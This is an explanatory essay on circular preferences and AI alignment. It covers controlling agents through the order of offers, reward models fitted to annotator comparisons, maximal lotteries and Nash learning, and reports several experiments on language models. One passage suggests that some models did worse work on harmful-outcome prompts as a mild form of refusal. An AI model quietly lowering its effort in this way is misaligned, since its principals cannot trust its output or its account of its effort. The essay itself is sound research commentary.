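Caution has drawbacks too. The cautious system under discussion would make some people better off when this left nobody worse off, and would otherwise tend to protect the status quo. Its proposer admitted that it would let a tyrant keep hoarding resources as long as the tyrant got some enjoyment from them. It also could not avoid weighing people against one another. If it found $100, it could give the money to Alice or to Bob without making anyone worse off, so it would need some other basis for choosing. A system that handed out most of the resources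 in the universe would face that choice constantly, and the weights it gave to different people could shape the future as much as a utility function would.

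## Whether a fixed utility function can control an agent with circular preferences

An observer with a full list of pairwise choices can predict McCulloch's six-neuron animal without a scale of value, and may be able to control it without one too. People can control an agent by promising it things it wants, by deciding the order in which it chooses or, if it is an AI system, by training it. Circular preferences seem to make an agent harder to motivate with promises but easier to steer through the order of its choices, and no set of scores a developer chooses will be right for every pair.

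### Promising an agent what it wants

Anyone who knows an agent's utility function should be able to motivate the agent by promising something that scores higher than what it would otherwise get. But if the agent has circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, promising it A motivates it when it would otherwise get B but deters it when it would otherwise get C.

A scale that fits an agent's choices well may still be useless for motivating it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model chose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving 1,000 people of a given religion. The researchers then fitted the same kind of random utility model as in *Utility Engineering* to these choices. The fitted scores predicted 94.4%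 of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work was the best in a competition. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged the results without seeing the promise. Zhou and Ackerman used the same method to test other changes to the prompt:

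| Comparison | Win rate of the first version, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try as hard as possible against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is consistent with chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays made a detectable difference.

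The models may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real. The result for harmful outcomes suggests that a promise can affect their work, but Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So the models could have done worse work as a mild form of refusal, without weighing outcomes.

Circular preferences are unlikely to explain why the promises failed, because the models' preferences passed Zhou and Ackerman's transitivity checks. The experiment shows that a good scale isn't enough to motivate a model. It can't show whether circular preferences would make things worse, because testing that would require models that stably have them. The experiment also concerns effort, and preferences may guide other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and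 which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

The finding also matters for money pumps, which only work on an agent that will give something up to get what it prefers. A model that picks one outcome over another in a questionnaire, but makes no extra effort to bring about the outcome it picked, may not give anything up for it either.

### Choosing the order of offers

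Suppose an agent with circular preferences chooses between two options, and then between the winner and the third. Whoever sets the order decides the result:

| Option held back | First choice | Last choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B over C | A over B | A |
| B | C over A | B over C | B |
| C | A over B | C over A | C |

The option held back until the end always wins, as it did for Temkin's car buyer. An agent that ranked A above B above C would end up with A whatever the order. A controller who relied on that ranking would be wrong about two of the three orders, and would do better with a list of pairwise choices than with a utility function. The agent also can't protect itself by refusing to pay for trades, because nobody charges for them.

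The controller can still get any result from an agent that looks ahead, but has to use a different order. If A is held back until the last choice, the agent can work out that A would beat B but lose to C. Picking B first would therefore leave it with A, while picking C would leave it with C. It prefers C to A, so it picks C. By the same reasoning, holding back B produces A, and holding back C produces B.

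Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and chooses by a rule that depends only on these preferences and the order of offers. If one order leads it to A, other orders will lead it to B and C. Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A throughout leaves the preferences unchanged, so the rule must lead to B under the new order. Repeating the replacement gives an order that leads to C. The agent can avoid this only by favouring one option for some further reason or by choosing at random.

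The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that whoever sets the order of votes can have almost unlimited control over the outcome. He considered policies that vary along two or more dimensions and voters who each prefer policies closer to their own ideal. If every voter always votes for whichever of the two policies on offer they prefer, and every policy loses to some other policy, then some series of majority votes leads from any policy to any other.

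Something similar can happen to a single agent that applies majority rule to its own values. Take the reader who prefers whichever philosopher does better on most of three counts, and suppose someone offers a series of replacements:

| | Depth | Elegance | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| First offer | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Second offer | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Third offer | 0 | 1 | 2 |

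Each offer is better than the one before it in two ways, so the reader accepts all three and ends up with a philosopher who is worse than the first in every way. A reader who knew all three offers in advance would accept the first and refuse the other two. A reader who added up the scores would refuse all three.

As with a money pump, the controller has to know the agent's preferences. The stakes may be tiny, but steering an agent around a circle of policies or medical treatments could matter a great deal.

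### Training on a single score

When a developer trains an AI system on a reward model, the circular preferences that matter are those in the human choices that produced the reward, because the developer isn't bargaining with an agent that already has preferences.

Suppose ten annotators compare three responses from a language model. Four rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. The tenth prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. As a group, they prefer A to B by 80% to 20%, B to C by 70% to 30%, and C to A by 60% to 40%. (At least one of the ten has to be circular for these figures to arise. The three majorities add up to 210%, and no mixture of rankings can exceed 200%.)

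When every pair is compared equally often, a reward model ranks responses by their average win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B and C each win 45%. The fitted scores put A about 0.41 above the other two, which implies that A beats each of them 60% of the time. In fact, A beats B more often than that and loses to C more often than it wins. Training at β = 10 multiplies the odds of the model answering A instead of C by about 58, although most annotators prefer C. With strong enough training, the model always answers A.

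Always answering A is defensible, because every answer loses to another and A loses by the smallest margin. But the score doesn't show that A loses to any answer.

When the majorities in a circle are equally large, a reward model has no basis for preferring any answer. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, 2025) trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 artificial comparisons between red, green and blue. The comparisons came from a simulated population that split evenly between three rankings, as in Condorcet's paradox. After training with a reward model, the language model named green every time. Small accidents of training probably determined which colour it chose.

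### How likely circles are among annotators

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study how often the majority's preferences form a circle. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and in a simulation about 6% of the ways of dividing annotators among those rankings produced a circle. They also prove that, with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one circle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

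The proof assumes that each annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses, and that these rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general version, each response has a weight, and no weight can be more than a fixed multiple of any other. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on.

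These assumptions make the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Under the general version, the chance that an annotator ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model could therefore fit the whole population of possible annotators perfectly. Circles arise only because the developer asks a few of them. If A's weight is twice B's, two thirds of the population prefer A, but a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will prefer B about 26% of the time. If the set of responses is fixed and their weights all differ, adding annotators makes circles rarer.

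Whether these circles matter depends on whom the system is for. If it should serve only those three annotators, their circles are real. If the annotators are a sample of a larger public, the circles are sampling error, and a reward model that smooths them out is working correctly. The public may also have circular preferences, but this theorem gives no reason to think so.

A circle among poor responses is harmless as long as one response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues show that such a winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, having a hundred times as many responses makes a winner roughly ten times less likely. This result needs the same assumptions, including the limit on the weights, which prevents any response from staying far ahead as more responses are added. That limit may be reasonable for poems, but less so for a factual question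 with one correct answer.

### Training towards a lottery

A system that can't satisfy every majority with one answer could vary its answers. A maximal lottery chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set so that no single option beats the lottery by majority on average. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. In the example with ten annotators, the maximal lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2.

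For three options in a circle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is 60 points between A and B, 40 between B and C, and 20 between C and A, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 40 : 20 : 60. To check this, compare the lottery with a rival that always answers A. The lottery ties when it draws A, loses by 60 points when it draws B and wins by 20 when it draws C, so its average margin is

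(1/3)(0) + (1/6)(−60) + (1/2)(20) = 0.

The average is also zero against a rival that always answers B or always answers C. C is the most likely answer, even though its average win rate is no better than B's, because A beats B so heavily that a rival that always answered A would win unless C had a large share.

If one response beats every other, the maximal lottery always picks it, but a reward model may not, even when the preferences aren't circular. In another experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two fifths of the simulated population ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. Most people put blue first, but red had the higher average win rate. The model trained on a reward nearly always answered red, while a model trained towards a maximal lottery nearly always answered blue. With the evenly balanced circle, the model trained towards a maximal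 lottery named each colour about a third of the time.

Developers can train towards such a lottery with Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. They first train a preference model to predict how often people would prefer one response to another. They then train the language model to produce responses that the preference model predicts people would prefer to an opponent's. The opponent is often an earlier version of the language model. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

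A model that always switched to the best reply would never reach it. If the opponent always answers A, the best reply is C. If the opponent then switches to C, the best reply is B, and the best reply to B is A, so the model would go round the circle forever. The methods avoid this by making small changes at each step or by averaging over many rounds.

Halpern and colleagues describe another argument for lotteries, based on how satisfied people are with the answers. Suppose each annotator's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how reliably annotators choose the response that satisfies them more. When η is large, the best possible average satisfaction can be at least η times what a fully optimised reward model achieves. It is at most about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no method that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee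 a lower ratio. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a typical user would notice a difference.

### Objections to lotteries

The obvious objection to a lottery is that people who ask the same question twice may get different answers. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) quotes the reply that "nothing could be fairer". That reply is good when people disagree about colours or jokes, but less convincing when someone wants medical advice, because a patient needs consistent instructions more than fairness between schools of medicine. A developer could draw an answer once and keep it, but then most annotators would again prefer some other answer to the one drawn.

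A lottery also stops the order of offers from controlling the system only if the system considers all the options together. Between two options, the maximal lottery always picks the majority's favourite, so if the system decided one pair at a time, the order of offers would determine its final choice.

The result can depend heavily on who the annotators are. If C led A by 51% to 49%, with the other majorities unchanged, the lottery would pick C 59% of the time, A 39% and B 2%. If A led C by 51% to 49% instead, A would beat both rivals and the lottery would always pick it. This two-point shift would mean that C, previously the most likely answer, was never picked, while A's average win rate would rise by only one point. Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative sample could align a model with the wrong values, and that a model trained only once may become outdated as people's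 preferences change.

Reward models have a related weakness, because their scores depend on which responses the developer includes. Suppose the annotators see three copies of C along with A and B. B's average win rate is now 57.5%, A's is 50% and C's is 47.5%, so the reward model ranks B first. This gives whoever assembles the list some control over the winner. Copies can also skew the ranking by accident, since language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Exact copies don't change A's or B's chances in a maximal lottery, which divides C's share among the copies. But according to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are.

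A further objection to preference models is that they can require more computation. A reward model needs to produce only six scores for six responses, but a preference model that compares every pair has to make 15 comparisons. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that one earlier method required both a separate preference model and a procedure for solving two-player games at each step, and it proposes a method that needs neither.

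### Results so far

The experiments on real language tasks are encouraging but provide little evidence about circular preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a text-summarising model trained by Nash learning beat the same model trained on a reward 59.8% of the time. Nash learning could have helped for reasons unrelated to circular preferences, such as the preference model judging summaries more accurately side by side than one at a time.

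Tsai, Nanda and colleagues independently tested a related method, Direct Nash Optimization, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). After three rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4o also rated the training responses and judged the comparisons, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and Mistral's average answer became more than five times as long.

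The practical version of the method also drops much of the original idea. In theory, the method compares each response with the model's other responses and approaches a Nash equilibrium, but Tsai and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each response from 0 to 6 and trained the model on pairs with clearly different ratings. Ratings are a scale, so the pairs for any one prompt can't form a circle. The gains therefore aren't evidence that the method handles circular preferences better than an ordinary reward model would.

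### Keeping a score but enforcing voting rules

Some researchers keep the single score and try to make it better reflect annotators' preferences. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) require the score to obey two rules from voting theory. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response must score higher. The same must hold when a majority prefers one response, as far as circular majority preferences allow.

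Standard training can break even the rule about unanimous preferences. A linear reward scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. Suppose three responses differ only in length, at 100, 200 and 300 words. A linear reward can score the longest highest or the shortest highest, but it can't score the 200-word response highest, even if every annotator ranks it first.

Nasipuri and his co-authors therefore add a separate correction to each response's score, and use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that satisfies the rules. If the majority's preferences contain a circle, they drop enough of those preferences to break it, but never a unanimous one. The corrections exist only for responses that the annotators compared, so only the weighted sum can score new responses. A second version of the program also adds a penalty for each preference that the weighted sum alone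 gets wrong.

The researchers tried this on 500 questions, for each of which five people had each ranked four AI-written statements. With the second version, the weighted sum contradicted 1.39% of the preferences that the program had to respect, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley–Terry model. For unanimous preferences, the figures were 0.44% and 2.24%. These percentages leave out any majority preferences that the program dropped to break circles. The researchers also fitted the scores to these same rankings, with 768 features to describe 2,000 statements, so the scores may do worse on new statements.

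The method removes circular preferences instead of representing them. For the ten annotators, it drops the narrowest majority, which preferred C to A, and leaves the ranking A, B, C. A system that maximised a reward with that ranking would always answer A, as it would with an ordinary reward model, but the developer would at least have a record of which majority the method dropped.
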